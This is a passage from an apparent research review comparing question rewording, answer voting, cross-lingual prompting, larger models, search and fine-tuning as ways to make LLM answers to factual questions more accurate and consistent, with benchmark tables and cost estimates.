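| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 7.6% | 19.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 40.2% | 56.6% | 72.2% |

A plurality vote over the answers to the SimpleQA rewordings would score between 38.4 and 49.2% for GPT-4.1 and between 16.3 and 31.0% for GPT-4o. The exact score depends on how much the wrong answers differ from one another. Voting would probably help less on TruthfulQA, because models tend to repeat common misconceptions across wordings.

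The last column is safer to read as an upper limit on the accuracy of voting than as a measure of what a model knows. Faghih and colleagues use it to estimate knowledge, arguing that a model is very unlikely to guess a right answer by chance when thousands of answers are possible. But models don't guess every possible answer equally often. Edinburgh is a sensible guess for the place where a Scottish painter died, even for a model that has learned nothing about the painter. Each extra wording also gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

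*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that newer models store facts they fail to recall. It tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95 to 98% of the facts when shown the passage that led up to them, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%. To count as knowing a fact, a model had to be right in most of its replies to each of four questions. Two were wordings of a direct question, such as where a certain band played its first gig, and two reversed it, asking which band played its first gig at that club. Reversing a question changes what it asks, so rewording alone might recover only some of the facts the models failed to recall.

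The failure rates measured by Yu and colleagues suggest roughly how a vote would affect GPT-5's accuracy. On the simple factual questions in SimpleQuestions, one rewording designed to cause errors made GPT-5 fail on 9.9% of the questions it had first answered correctly. At least one of five such rewordings caused a failure on 26.0%. If each of the five failed as often as the single one, the questions with any failure had about two failures on average, so a vote would usually keep the right answer. For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation gives almost four failures out of five, so a vote would often lose the right answer. Ordinary rewordings would probably do less harm to both models.

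### Letting the model read its own rewordings

Faghih and colleagues also tried a method without voting, which they call self-paraphrasing. In a single reply, the model rewords the question several ways, then gives one answer based on the rewordings and the original. They also instructed the model to say so if it didn't know the answer. Doing the rewording in a separate call made no meaningful difference.

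On a subset of SimpleQA, six of the seven models tested gave more right answers when their answers were combined. Most of them also gave many more wrong ones. The last column below shows the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8% | 50.0 → 50.2% | 44.1 → 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4% | 25.5 → 18.9% | 45.0 → 49.3% |
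| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3% | 39.5 → 68.2% | 18.9 → 15.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.0 → 5.8% | 39.2 → 54.0% | 9.3 → 9.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7 → 4.0% | 48.3 → 76.3% | 5.3 → 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 → 2.0% | 3.7 → 10.8% | 21.3 → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 → 1.1% | 2.4 → 21.8% | 17.2 → 4.8% |

GPT-3.5 attempted another 31.8% of the questions when given its rewordings. Its right answers increased by 3.1 percentage points and its wrong answers by 28.7. The rewordings seem mainly to have made GPT-3.5 guess more often, although Faghih and colleagues describe self-paraphrasing as a way to recover knowledge that the model fails to retrieve. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B became more accurate on the questions they attempted, and GPT-4o did so by attempting fewer. GPT-4.1 has the most encouraging result, with 2.4 points more right answers and almost no more wrong ones, though this is a modest gain on a limited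 test.

A model's willingness to answer can change its SimpleQA score without any rewording. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) required models to answer every question, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.7%. In Faghih and colleagues' main test, the same model declined 95.9% of the questions and scored 0.9% with the original wording. That 4.8-point difference is much larger than the one point it gained from self-paraphrasing. Qwen3-8B, however, scored 3.0% in both studies, even though it declined about half of the questions in Faghih and colleagues' study.

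Even a real gain might not come from the rewordings. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning before answering helps models recall simple facts, although such questions have no steps to work through. Any writing about a subject may make the right answer easier to retrieve. Faghih and colleagues compared self-paraphrasing only with an ordinary prompt. Comparing it with the same amount of ordinary reasoning would show whether the rewordings themselves help.

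### Other languages and other interpretations

The largest gains on factual questions come from format variants that change the language. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 18,000 questions in 13 languages about facts in Wikidata. They prompted the model to translate a question into another language, answer it in that language and translate the answer back. In one variant, the model itself chose the language after considering where the fact came from.

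| Method | All questions | Questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| One answer after reasoning, same language | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| 13 such answers, vote | 61.2% | 70.0% |
| One answer in a language the model chose | 70.4% | 75.5% |
| One answer in each of 13 languages, vote | 72.3% | 74.1% |
| 13 answers in languages the model chose, vote | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Right in at least one of the 13 languages | 86.3% | 87.2% |

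Voting over 13 answers in the same language did no better than a single reasoned answer. Voting across 13 languages did much better, gaining 17.7 points over one direct answer. A single answer in a language the model chose gained 15.8 points with one call instead of 13, and for English questions it beat the 13-language vote. The best method combined language choice with voting, and the voting added 4.6 points overall and 2.2 for English questions.

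English speakers will probably see smaller gains than the overall figures. Direct answers to questions in Japanese were right only 39.3% of the time, which left far more room for improvement than in English. Reasoning in English also accounted for about half of the best method's improvement on English questions.

Diskind and colleagues ran a second test on facts about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the 12 languages tested. One question, in Italian, asked where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied law. The model answered the University of Buenos Aires, an obvious guess, when it worked in English, but correctly answered the National University of La Plata when it worked in Spanish. A plurality vote would return the wrong answer if several other languages produced the same guess and only Spanish produced the right answer.

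On this test, at least one language produced the right answer for 79.3% of the questions, but a plurality vote scored 53.4%. A rule that could also select an answer given by only a few languages scored 54.0%. Some of the 79.3% must be lucky guesses, as Diskind and colleagues acknowledge, but both rules clearly missed many right answers that the model could produce.

*Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) varied how a model interpreted yes-or-no questions. On BoolQ, GPT-3.5 scored 54.9% when it answered directly. Three interpretations scored 75.2, 65.3 and 60.1%, and a vote over them scored 72.6%, which was nearly 6 points above their average but below the best one. The interpretations averaged 12 points above the direct question, so about two thirds of the vote's 17.7-point gain came from asking a more useful question. An interpretation can also settle an ambiguity that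 a faithful rewording would leave open, so this result is a poor guide to the effect of rewording alone.

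## Is a reworded question a better use of an extra call than the alternatives?

For factual questions, a reworded question is probably not a better use of an extra call than the alternatives, unless the model is very cheap to run. In the broadest comparison so far, voting over rewordings beat repeated sampling of one wording by 0.9 percentage points. On the benchmark where the researchers also tried larger models, one call to the next larger model did better than a vote over the smaller model's answers.

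### What four rewordings cost

A system that votes over k rewordings makes k + 1 calls, one to write the rewordings and k to answer them. Calls differ in length, so the number of calls is a poor measure of the compute used. Suppose the question and its instructions take up 200 tokens, and the model writes 250 tokens of reasoning and answer. The rewriting call reads 300 tokens and writes 150. One ordinary answer then uses 450 tokens, while a vote over four rewordings uses 4 × 450 + 450 = 2,250, five times as many.

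Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for simple, high-volume tasks, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. The four answers cost $0.00058 in total and the rewriting call costs $0.000105, which together come to 4.7 times the price of one answer. At current prices, 1,000 questions would cost:

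| Method | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, one answer | $0.15 |
| Haiku 5.5, four samples of one wording | $0.58 |
| Haiku 5.5, four rewordings | $0.69 |
| Sonnet 5.5, one answer | $2.90 |
| Opus 5.5, one answer | $5.80 |
| Haiku 5.5, one answer with a web search | about $11 |
| Fable 5.2, one answer | $11.60 |
| Sonnet 5.5, four rewordings | $13.70 |

The waiting time grows much less than the cost, because the four answers can run in parallel. If a model takes half a second to start and writes 100 tokens a second, a 250-token answer takes 3 seconds. The 150-token rewriting call takes 2 seconds and has to finish first, so the vote over rewordings takes about 5 seconds, compared with 14 if the calls run one after another. Four samples of the original wording would still take about 3 seconds. In practice, neither vote can finish until its slowest answer arrives.

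Rewriting the question takes up a larger share of the cost when the model answers from memory without reasoning. Suppose each answer reads 50 tokens and writes 10, and the rewriting call reads 100 and writes 80. The rewriting call then costs more than all four answers together, and the whole vote, including that call, costs nine times as much as one answer. Hand-written templates avoid this expense, but they only cover the kinds of questions they were written for.

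### Rewording against repeated sampling

*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, by Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler of Amazon Web Services, compares several ways to vary the answers. The researchers took 400 questions from each of six benchmarks: MMLU, its translation into 14 languages (MMMLU), a test with images (MMMU), Humanity's Last Exam, a set of mathematics problems, and film reviews to be labelled positive or negative. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered every question, with up to 200 words of reasoning for each.

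One method had Haiku reword each question and then voted over the answers. Another added random typing errors to the question. A third, self-consistency, repeated the question in its original wording. All three sampled their answers at random, so rewording and typing errors added to the variation that random sampling already produced.

| Method | Gain over one call | 95% interval | Questions with conflicting answers |
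|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 1.79 points | 0.88 to 2.71 | 27.4% |
| Typing errors | 1.25 points | 0.25 to 2.21 | 37.8% |
| Self-consistency | 0.92 points | 0.04 to 1.79 | 22.8% |

The last column leaves out the film reviews, on which the answers almost never conflicted. Typing errors caused the most disagreement but helped less than rewording, so a method that produces more varied answers isn't necessarily better. On the mathematics set, typing errors made the answers conflict for 38.0% of questions, compared with 8.3% for rewording, perhaps because a small slip can change a formula. On the image test, altering the picture and the question together lowered accuracy from 66.1% with a single call to 65.1%.

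Kozodoi and colleagues calculate that rewording gained about 1.5 times as much accuracy per extra dollar as self-consistency. They also had the larger models Sonnet and Opus write the rewordings for Haiku. Average accuracy was 71.5% with either Haiku's own rewordings or Sonnet's, and 71.1% with Opus's, although the larger models cost three to five times as much for this step. Using a better model to write the rewordings therefore doesn't seem necessary.

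### How much of the gain comes from voting

The advantage over self-consistency is statistically significant, but it amounts to only about 21 of the 2,400 questions. The two methods also didn't always use the same number of votes, because Kozodoi and colleagues chose two, four or six for each method and benchmark, using separate questions. On MMMLU they chose six for rewording and two for self-consistency, and rewording's lead there (1.5 points) was among its largest. On four other benchmarks, self-consistency had more votes than rewording.

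Voting between two answers doesn't improve expected accuracy if the software breaks ties at random. If the answers agree, the vote returns that answer, and if they disagree, it returns one of them at random. This is equivalent to always choosing one of the two at random, so the expected accuracy is the average of their accuracies.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that a similar rule holds for larger even numbers of votes when a question has two possible answers. Four independent votes are exactly as accurate as three, and six are as accurate as five. A fourth vote can affect the result only by turning a two-to-one lead into a tie, and such a tie is equally likely to come from a lead for the right answer or for the wrong one.

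On the image test, rewording with two votes gained 2.0 points, or eight questions. That gain can't have come from voting. Either the rewordings were easier for Haiku to answer than the original questions, or the gain was luck. Self-consistency with two votes gained 1.25 points on MMMLU, where the wording never changed, so that gain must be luck.

Both conclusions assume that k is the number of votes, as it is in the paper's formula. However, an appendix refers to k + 1 candidates and shows five votes at k = 4, one of them from the original wording. If the main results also counted that vote, k = 2 means three votes, which can help.

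The appendix's worked example is also inconsistent. The question is just "Tariffs and quotas", followed by four options, and the right answer is that they lower the amount of a product sold domestically. Haiku chose a wrong option for the original wording and two rewordings, and the right one for two other rewordings that mentioned domestic sales. The paper reports a three-to-two vote for the right answer, but the answers it lists favor the wrong one by three to two. Without the original wording, the vote would be a tie.

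The two successful rewordings completed an unfinished question, and the rewriter had answer options that showed what was missing. An ordinary question such as "Where did Anne Redpath die?" is already complete and comes with no options.

None of the six benchmarks measures how well a model recalls simple facts in its own words. Three are multiple-choice tests, and the film reviews and the mathematics set require no factual recall. Humanity's Last Exam has some open questions, but Haiku answered only about 3% of that test correctly. The SimpleQA results from Faghih and colleagues are more relevant to factual questions. In those results, the majority grade was almost never better than the grade for the original wording, although voting over grades understates the benefit.

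### Earlier results on reasoning problems

Two papers from 2024 had already found that varying the wording of mathematics problems works better than repeated sampling. In *Self-Para-Consistency*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write two rewordings of each problem, then solve all three versions with deterministic decoding. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a vote over the three solutions scored 83.8%, compared with 76.8% for a single solution and 81.5% to 83.7% for a vote over ten sampled solutions to the original, depending on how random the sampling was.

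The count of three leaves out the call that wrote the rewordings, so the saving is smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues also put the original problem beside each rewording, because the rewordings sometimes lost information. Giving a model two versions of a problem may help even without a vote, and the comparison doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of voting.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, used a cleaner design. They always generated 40 solutions per problem, but spread them over one, two, four or eight rewordings. These are GPT-3.5's results on two of their four tests:

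| Source of the 40 solutions | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 76.3% | 52.8% |
| One rewording | 72.2% | 48.4% |
| Two rewordings | 76.0% | 52.8% |
| Four rewordings | 77.7% | 56.0% |
| Eight rewordings | 79.3% | 55.6% |

A single rewording did worse than the original question in seven of the eight combinations of model and test, but eight rewordings together did better than the original in every combination. Because the number of solutions was held fixed, this is good evidence that varying the wording helped. It also shows that rewordings can be worse on average than the original and still produce a better combined answer.

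The gains were smaller for GPT-4, the strongest model. It solved between zero and four more problems per 100 on each test, using rewordings modelled on examples that had worked well before. Finding those examples required problems with known answers.

### Stopping early

Many questions don't need all the planned votes. A system that plans five votes can stop as soon as three answers agree, because any remaining votes can't change the result. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 90% of the time, this rule needs 3.3 answers on average.

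Other rules save more calls by accepting a small risk of a different result. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes Adaptive-Consistency, which uses the votes for the two leading answers to estimate the chance that the leader would stay ahead if voting continued forever. Before any votes are counted, it treats every possible split between the two as equally likely. Three votes to none give a 94% chance, and four to none give 97%. A system that requires 95% would therefore stop after four matching answers, but with one dissenting vote it would need seven answers, six of them for the leader. The 95% is the chance that the leading answer would stay ahead, not the chance that it is right.

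*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews several other rules. One stops when the last few answers agree, and another divides a fixed number of samples among many questions, giving more to the uncertain ones. The rule in *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's confidence in each answer. Across five reasoning benchmarks, it reduced the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 points of a full vote.

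A system can also decide after one answer whether to vote. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics with two very small models, of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Voting over five samples replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3 to 10.5% of problems, and a wrong answer with a right one on 4 to 12.5%. In most of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes.

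Yang and colleagues therefore voted only when signs such as the model's uncertainty about each token suggested that the first answer might be wrong. This cut computation by 36 to 79% and kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting, though the 98% figure is very uncertain. In the case with the largest saving, the system skipped the vote on 99% of problems, so voting had almost no effect there.

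These savings come from repeated sampling, and rewordings would probably save less. To stop early, the system has to collect answers one at a time or in small groups, which gives up much of the time saved by running them in parallel. If one call writes all the rewordings, stopping early also wastes the unused ones. And a model can be confident in a wrong answer that only a different wording would change, so a system that rewords only when the first answer looks doubtful would miss that error.

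A developer can test whether voting is likely to help before using it on every question. Liu shows that a developer can bound the accuracy of a larger vote by asking the model each question in a set with known answers twice. A vote of three is certain to beat a single answer if the model gets exactly one of the two answers right on more than twice as many questions as it gets both wrong.

Suppose both answers are right for 45% of questions, only one is right for 30%, and neither is right for 25%. These figures fail the test because 30 is less than twice 25. A single answer is right 60% of the time. If each question has two possible answers, a majority vote of three answers could be right anywhere from 56.3% to 67.5% of the time. The test assumes the software draws each wording at random from the same source, and its result is less certain when the set of questions is small.

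### A stronger model

Kozodoi and colleagues compared three sizes of Claude 4.5 on MMMLU, from the small Haiku to the large Opus:

| Model | One call | Self-consistency | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 79.75% | 81.00% | 82.50% |
| Sonnet | 85.50% | 86.75% | 87.50% |
| Opus | 88.25% | 88.25% | 88.50% |

The gain from rewording fell from 2.75 points for Haiku to 0.25 for Opus, or one question out of 400. Haiku with rewording was 3 points less accurate than a single call to Sonnet. These figures are not very precise, since another table in the paper gives 81.70% for what seems to be the same test of Haiku with rewording, but either figure is well below Sonnet's.

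When both models were current, asking Sonnet 4.5 once was also cheaper than taking a vote over four rewordings with Haiku 4.5. *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)*, from the cloud cost tracking company Finout, lists Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Sonnet 4.5 cost three times as much, while a vote over four rewordings costs nearly five times as much as one answer.

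The larger model has since lost that price advantage over Haiku. Sonnet 5.5 costs 20 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, so four rewordings with Haiku now cost less than a quarter of one Sonnet answer. Further up the range, Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Sonnet 5.5, and Fable 5.2 twice as much as Opus 5.5, so one answer from the larger model is still cheaper than four rewordings with the smaller one. OpenAI's *Flagship models* shows a similar pattern, with a tenfold price difference between its cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, and GPT-6.1 Terra, but only a twofold difference between Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

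*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) shows that one answer from a larger model can beat a vote over many answers from a smaller one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers from Qwen2.5-3B used about 4,800 tokens and scored 89.0%, while one answer from Qwen2.5-7B, which has a little over twice as many parameters, used 285 tokens and scored 90.1%. But on the harder MATH-500, 16 votes from the smaller model scored 69.3%, slightly more than the 67.9% of one answer from the larger. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer was a worse use of tokens than repeated sampling.

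Free-answer factual questions show larger differences between models. In Yu and colleagues' tests with the original wording, the accuracies were:

| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.1% | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 69.5% |

The smallest gain in the table, from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-32B, was nearly 5 points on each test. Some models may have been more willing to guess than others, which could explain part of the difference, but probably not the gap of 34 to 58 points between the first and last rows.

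A more accurate model doesn't always give more stable answers. Yu and colleagues trained two programs to find harmful rewordings. On SimpleQuestions, one rewording per question from the smaller program turned 33% of DeepSeek-V3's right answers wrong, compared with 23% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for GPT-5. A developer who mainly wants the same answer to every wording should measure stability before paying for a larger model.

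### Looking the fact up

A search can supply a fact that the model never learned, which voting over the model's own answers can't reliably do. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of reading the results. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes 2,500 tokens. If Haiku 5.5 reads four such pages, each question costs about 1.1 cents, which is 16 times the price of four rewordings but slightly less than one Fable 5.2 answer without a search. The same search with Sonnet 5.5 costs about 3.3 cents.

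Wording still matters when a system searches for documents, because it affects which ones the search finds. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* measured this with a system that retrieves five Wikipedia passages for each question. For two rewordings of the same TriviaQA question, on average 32.5% of the passages that either search found were found by both, which is roughly two or three shared passages out of five.

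Llama-3.1-8B gave matching answers for 77.8% of pairs of rewordings when each rewording had its own search, and for 88.5% when all of them used the same passages. On HotpotQA, the figures were 62.5% and 71.9%. Searching once and reusing the passages for every rewording can therefore make the model's answers more alike, and it also saves money. But every answer then depends on the same search, so if it returns a page about another person with the same name, all the answers may be wrong.

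### Training the model to answer rewordings alike

With training, most of the extra computation happens once, at the start. Sadrieh (2026) points out in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that voting requires extra computation for every question and leaves the model as sensitive to wording as before.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models on multiple-choice questions and their rewordings. The training taught each model to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was still right. The spread in this table is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of a general-knowledge question, converted from Choi's logarithmic score and averaged over questions.

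| Model | Spread | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 → 16.2 points | 78.1 → 79.8% | 73.8 → 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.8 → 13.8 points | 69.7 → 73.5% | 34.4 → 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9 → 13.2 points | 80.2 → 82.1% | 94.2 → 95.1% |

All three models became more stable and more accurate on general knowledge, by about as much as rewording gained for Haiku or a little more. But Llama lost 5.3 points in mathematics. Its large gain in stability is also partly due to Choi keeping only questions on which the untrained Llama had been inconsistent. Almost any change to Llama would probably have made it look more stable on those questions. The other two models, which were not used to select the questions, improved much less.

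Here too, a larger model did better. The untrained Llama-3.1-70B had a spread of 10.7 points and scored 86.9% on general knowledge. If the trained models write out their restatements and checks each time they answer, they will also use more tokens per question.

The Capital One and Maryland researchers got larger gains with a system that looks facts up. They rewarded the model for giving similar answers to different rewordings and for answering correctly. On TriviaQA, their method raised agreement between Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 77.8 to 91.3%. Exact match rose from 56 to 77%, but relaxed match rose only from 74 to 83%. Much of the 21-point gain in exact match therefore seems to come from writing answers in the expected form.

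They also tested the two rewards separately on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B:

| Reward | Exact match | Agreement across rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Right answers only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding only agreement made the model more stable but less accurate than rewarding only right answers. Rewarding both made the model most stable and most accurate, but it requires training questions with known answers.

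Sadrieh changed how a model learns from several wordings at once. For 57% of the model's parameters, at least two wordings of an instruction pushed in opposite directions, and ordinary averaging cancelled about a fifth of the update's size. When all parameters were trained, two methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy.

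Whether training is worth the expense depends on how many questions the system will answer. In the example at the start of this section, voting over four rewordings adds $0.54 per 1,000 questions at Haiku 5.5's prices. If an open model cost the same to run and $1,000 to train, training would become cheaper than voting after about 1.9 million questions, provided it didn't make the replies longer. Many users can't retrain the model they use. OpenAI, for example, has closed fine-tuning to new customers.

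## Does the combined answer stay the same when the user words the question differently?

Combining answers probably makes it somewhat more likely that two people who word the same question differently will get the same reply. We don't know how much more likely for factual questions, because the closest experiment tested instructions for labelling text. In theory, the benefit is small when the model is nearly undecided between two answers, and it can almost disappear if the rewordings stay close to what each user typed.

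### How to test it

Suppose one user asks "Where did Anne Redpath die?" and another asks "In which city did Anne Redpath's life end?" An end-to-end test runs the whole procedure on each question, including rewording it, grouping the answers and breaking ties, and then checks whether the two combined answers match. Repeating this for many pairs of questions gives the share of pairs that match. The test also needs a baseline, the share that match when the model answers each wording only once, because the model may already give the same answer to both.

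Agreement among the votes within one run doesn't measure this, as two invented results show:

| First user's votes | Second user's votes | Same combined answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Edinburgh | 5 London | No |
| 3 Edinburgh, 2 London | 3 Edinburgh, 2 London | Yes |

In the first row, both runs have a vote share of 100%, but the users get different answers. In the second row, the vote share is only 60% and the users get the same answer.

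The two starting questions should come from different people, because one model's rewordings may be more alike than the questions people type. It also helps to run the procedure twice from the same question, since some mismatches may have nothing to do with wording. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, warns that replies can vary between runs even when random sampling is off.

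### More stable, but not always more accurate

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and let A be the chance that a user's answer is right. Two users get the same answer if both are right or both are wrong, so if their results are independent, the chance of a match is

A² + (1 − A)²

If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, two single answers match 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). A vote over five answers is right 68.3% of the time, so two such votes match 57% of the time.

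| Chance that one answer is right | Two single answers match | Two five-vote answers match | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 98% | 99.1% |
| 80% | 68% | 89% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 52% | 57% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 52% | 57% | 31.7% |
| 20% | 68% | 89% | 5.8% |

The answers match equally often at 60% and 40% accuracy, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. Voting raises stability by 5 points in both cases, but at 40% it also lowers accuracy by 8 points, which a developer who measured only stability would miss.

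Voting also helps little when the rewordings split almost evenly between two answers. If 60% of rewordings produce one answer and 40% the other, it takes 25 votes per question for the combined answers to two different wordings to match 74% of the time. At a 50/50 split, no number of votes helps.

### When the rewordings depend on the user's wording

These figures assume that the software draws both users' rewordings at random from the same large collection. In practice, the rewriter starts from what the user typed, so "Where did Anne Redpath die?" tends to produce questions about dying, and the other wording tends to produce questions about the end of a life.

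In the earlier example, the model answers good wordings correctly 80% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time, for an average of 60%. As an extreme case, suppose half of users choose good wordings and half choose bad ones, and every rewording is as good or bad as the original question.

| Wordings the two users chose | Two single answers match | Two five-vote answers match |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 68% | 89% |
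| Both bad | 52% | 57% |
| One good, one bad | 44% | 34% |
| Random pair of users | 52% | 53% |

When one user chooses the good wording and the other the bad one, voting makes their answers less alike, because it pushes the first user's answer towards the right one and the second user's towards the wrong one. For a random pair of users, the benefit of voting falls from 5 points to about 1. With very many votes, the answers of users who chose different wordings would almost never match.

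Real rewriters probably fall between this case and a shared collection. One that makes near-copies, as Qwen3-8B mostly did for Yu and colleagues, is closer to this case. One that varies the wording more is closer to the shared collection, but it may change the meaning. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, one author read 240 reworded robot instructions that a language model had approved and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. That is one person's judgement, and robot instructions may be harder to reword than factual questions. But if two sets of rewordings change the meaning in different ways, the two users may receive answers to different questions.

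Rewordings also keep false assumptions from the user's question. Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, in 1903 and 1911. If a user asks "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?", every faithful rewording will include the false third prize, and a filter for meaning drift should reject any rewording that drops it. The most common answer might well be 1911. Another user who asks how many Nobel Prizes Curie won will probably get the right answer, two, which contradicts the first answer. An end-to-end test wouldn't detect this conflict, because the two questions differ in meaning.

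In an example from *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, a user asks why a t-test, a common way to compare the averages of two groups, shows a significant difference, but the user's data break the test's assumptions. The model explains the difference without questioning the choice of test. Voting can sometimes help with such questions. In another example, the prompt asked how a text's introduction, results and conclusion were connected, although they were inconsistent. The majority of five replies to that one wording pointed out the inconsistency. A majority vote can expose a false assumption only if most of the replies point it out.

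### The closest experiment

Jingyuan Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, came closest to running the end-to-end test. Liu wrote 20 versions of an instruction, half formal and half conversational, that told a model to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer required, such as a person, a number or a location. With deterministic decoding, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the version.

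Liu then took votes over different sets of versions and compared the winning labels. Two single versions gave the same label 71% of the time on average. Agreement rose to nearly 90% with five versions in each vote and to 95% with ten. Average accuracy also rose by about 9% with ten versions.

This is good evidence that voting can make results more repeatable, but the figures are probably too high for a deployed system. There were only 20 versions, so if Liu drew the sets at random, two sets of ten would share five versions on average. With deterministic decoding, those five would give the same answers in both sets. Two sets of five would share only 1.25 versions on average, so the overlap affects the figure of nearly 90% less. Liu also wrote all the versions and notes that several researchers would have produced more variety. And because the sets came from one collection, the experiment couldn't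 test whether rewordings stay too close to each user's own question.

The voting results come only from Liu's first task, which required almost no factual knowledge. The second task did require it, since the models had to rate 1,200 political statements on a six-level scale of truth. Liu concludes that models are more stable on tasks that rely on knowledge, and describes their errors as "stubborn consistency", meaning that they repeat the same wrong answer whatever the wording. The figures don't fully support this, because the labels from two versions of the instruction matched exactly on only 46 to 71% of the statements. The standard deviation of these agreement rates was low, but that means only that most pairs of versions had similar rates.

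### What other studies compared

The other studies of combined answers didn't test this end to end. Faghih and colleagues compared the majority grade with the grade for the original wording, not with a second majority grade. Kamoda and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* started each vote from a single version of the question.

*Mind Your Format* came closer to answering this question because it repeated its tests with several random sets of five templates. But it compared only the sets' accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. Seleznyov and colleagues' measure of spread has the same limitation.

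*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared voting and averaging as ways to combine the grades that models gave texts under reworded prompts, and measured how well each method's grades correlated with human ratings. On three sets of texts, the most common grade had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.47, and the average grade 0.54 to 0.55. Accepting a grade only if more than half of the prompts agreed on it had the highest correlation, 0.55 to 0.63. Much of that advantage probably came from leaving out disputed texts. When the researchers used the average grade for those texts instead, the result beat plain averaging on only one of the three sets. These figures don't measure whether a second group of reworded prompts would have produced the same grades.

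### Chain of Guidance

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, report much larger gains in stability from a method that replaces the vote with a multiple-choice question. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 rewords a question in four ways, for instance by using synonyms or changing the sentence structure.
2. The model being tested answers all five wordings separately.
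3. The model shortens each answer to a few words.
4. For each wording, the model sees the list of short answers, plus "Don't know the correct answer", and chooses the option that seems most correct.

Raj and colleagues tested nine models on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. A classifier scored how strongly the answers to each question implied one another, with higher scores for more agreement:

| Model | Direct answers | Chain of Guidance |
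|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.2 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.5 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.5 | 57.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.8 | 47.8 |

The scores rose for all nine models. Some of the increase probably comes from shorter answers, because two long replies can name the same fact and still differ in their details. Raj and colleagues found that their measures gave low scores to long answers that meant nearly the same thing.

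This isn't an end-to-end test either, because all five wordings choose from one shared list. Two users would start separate runs, each with its own list. If every answer in the second user's run is London, the model can't choose Edinburgh for that user, even if it would have chosen Edinburgh from a list with both. As described, the method also puts the answer to the original question on the list and treats it as correct. If the tests used a known right answer for this, they gave the models help that a deployed system can't provide.

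The paper's accuracy figures come from a different experiment, in which Raj and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on answers that GPT-4 had produced with the method. People then graded the trained model's direct answers to the test questions.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Accuracy | Pairs of wordings with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.9% | 32.6% |
| Ordinary training | 52.3% | 32.5% |
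| Training with Chain of Guidance | 53.1% | 34.7% |

Compared with ordinary training, the method raised accuracy by 0.8 points and the share of pairs in which both answers were right by 2.2 points. The test used only about 80 original questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. The results also don't show whether the prompting method makes GPT-4's own answers more accurate.

### Does reasoning make a model less sensitive?

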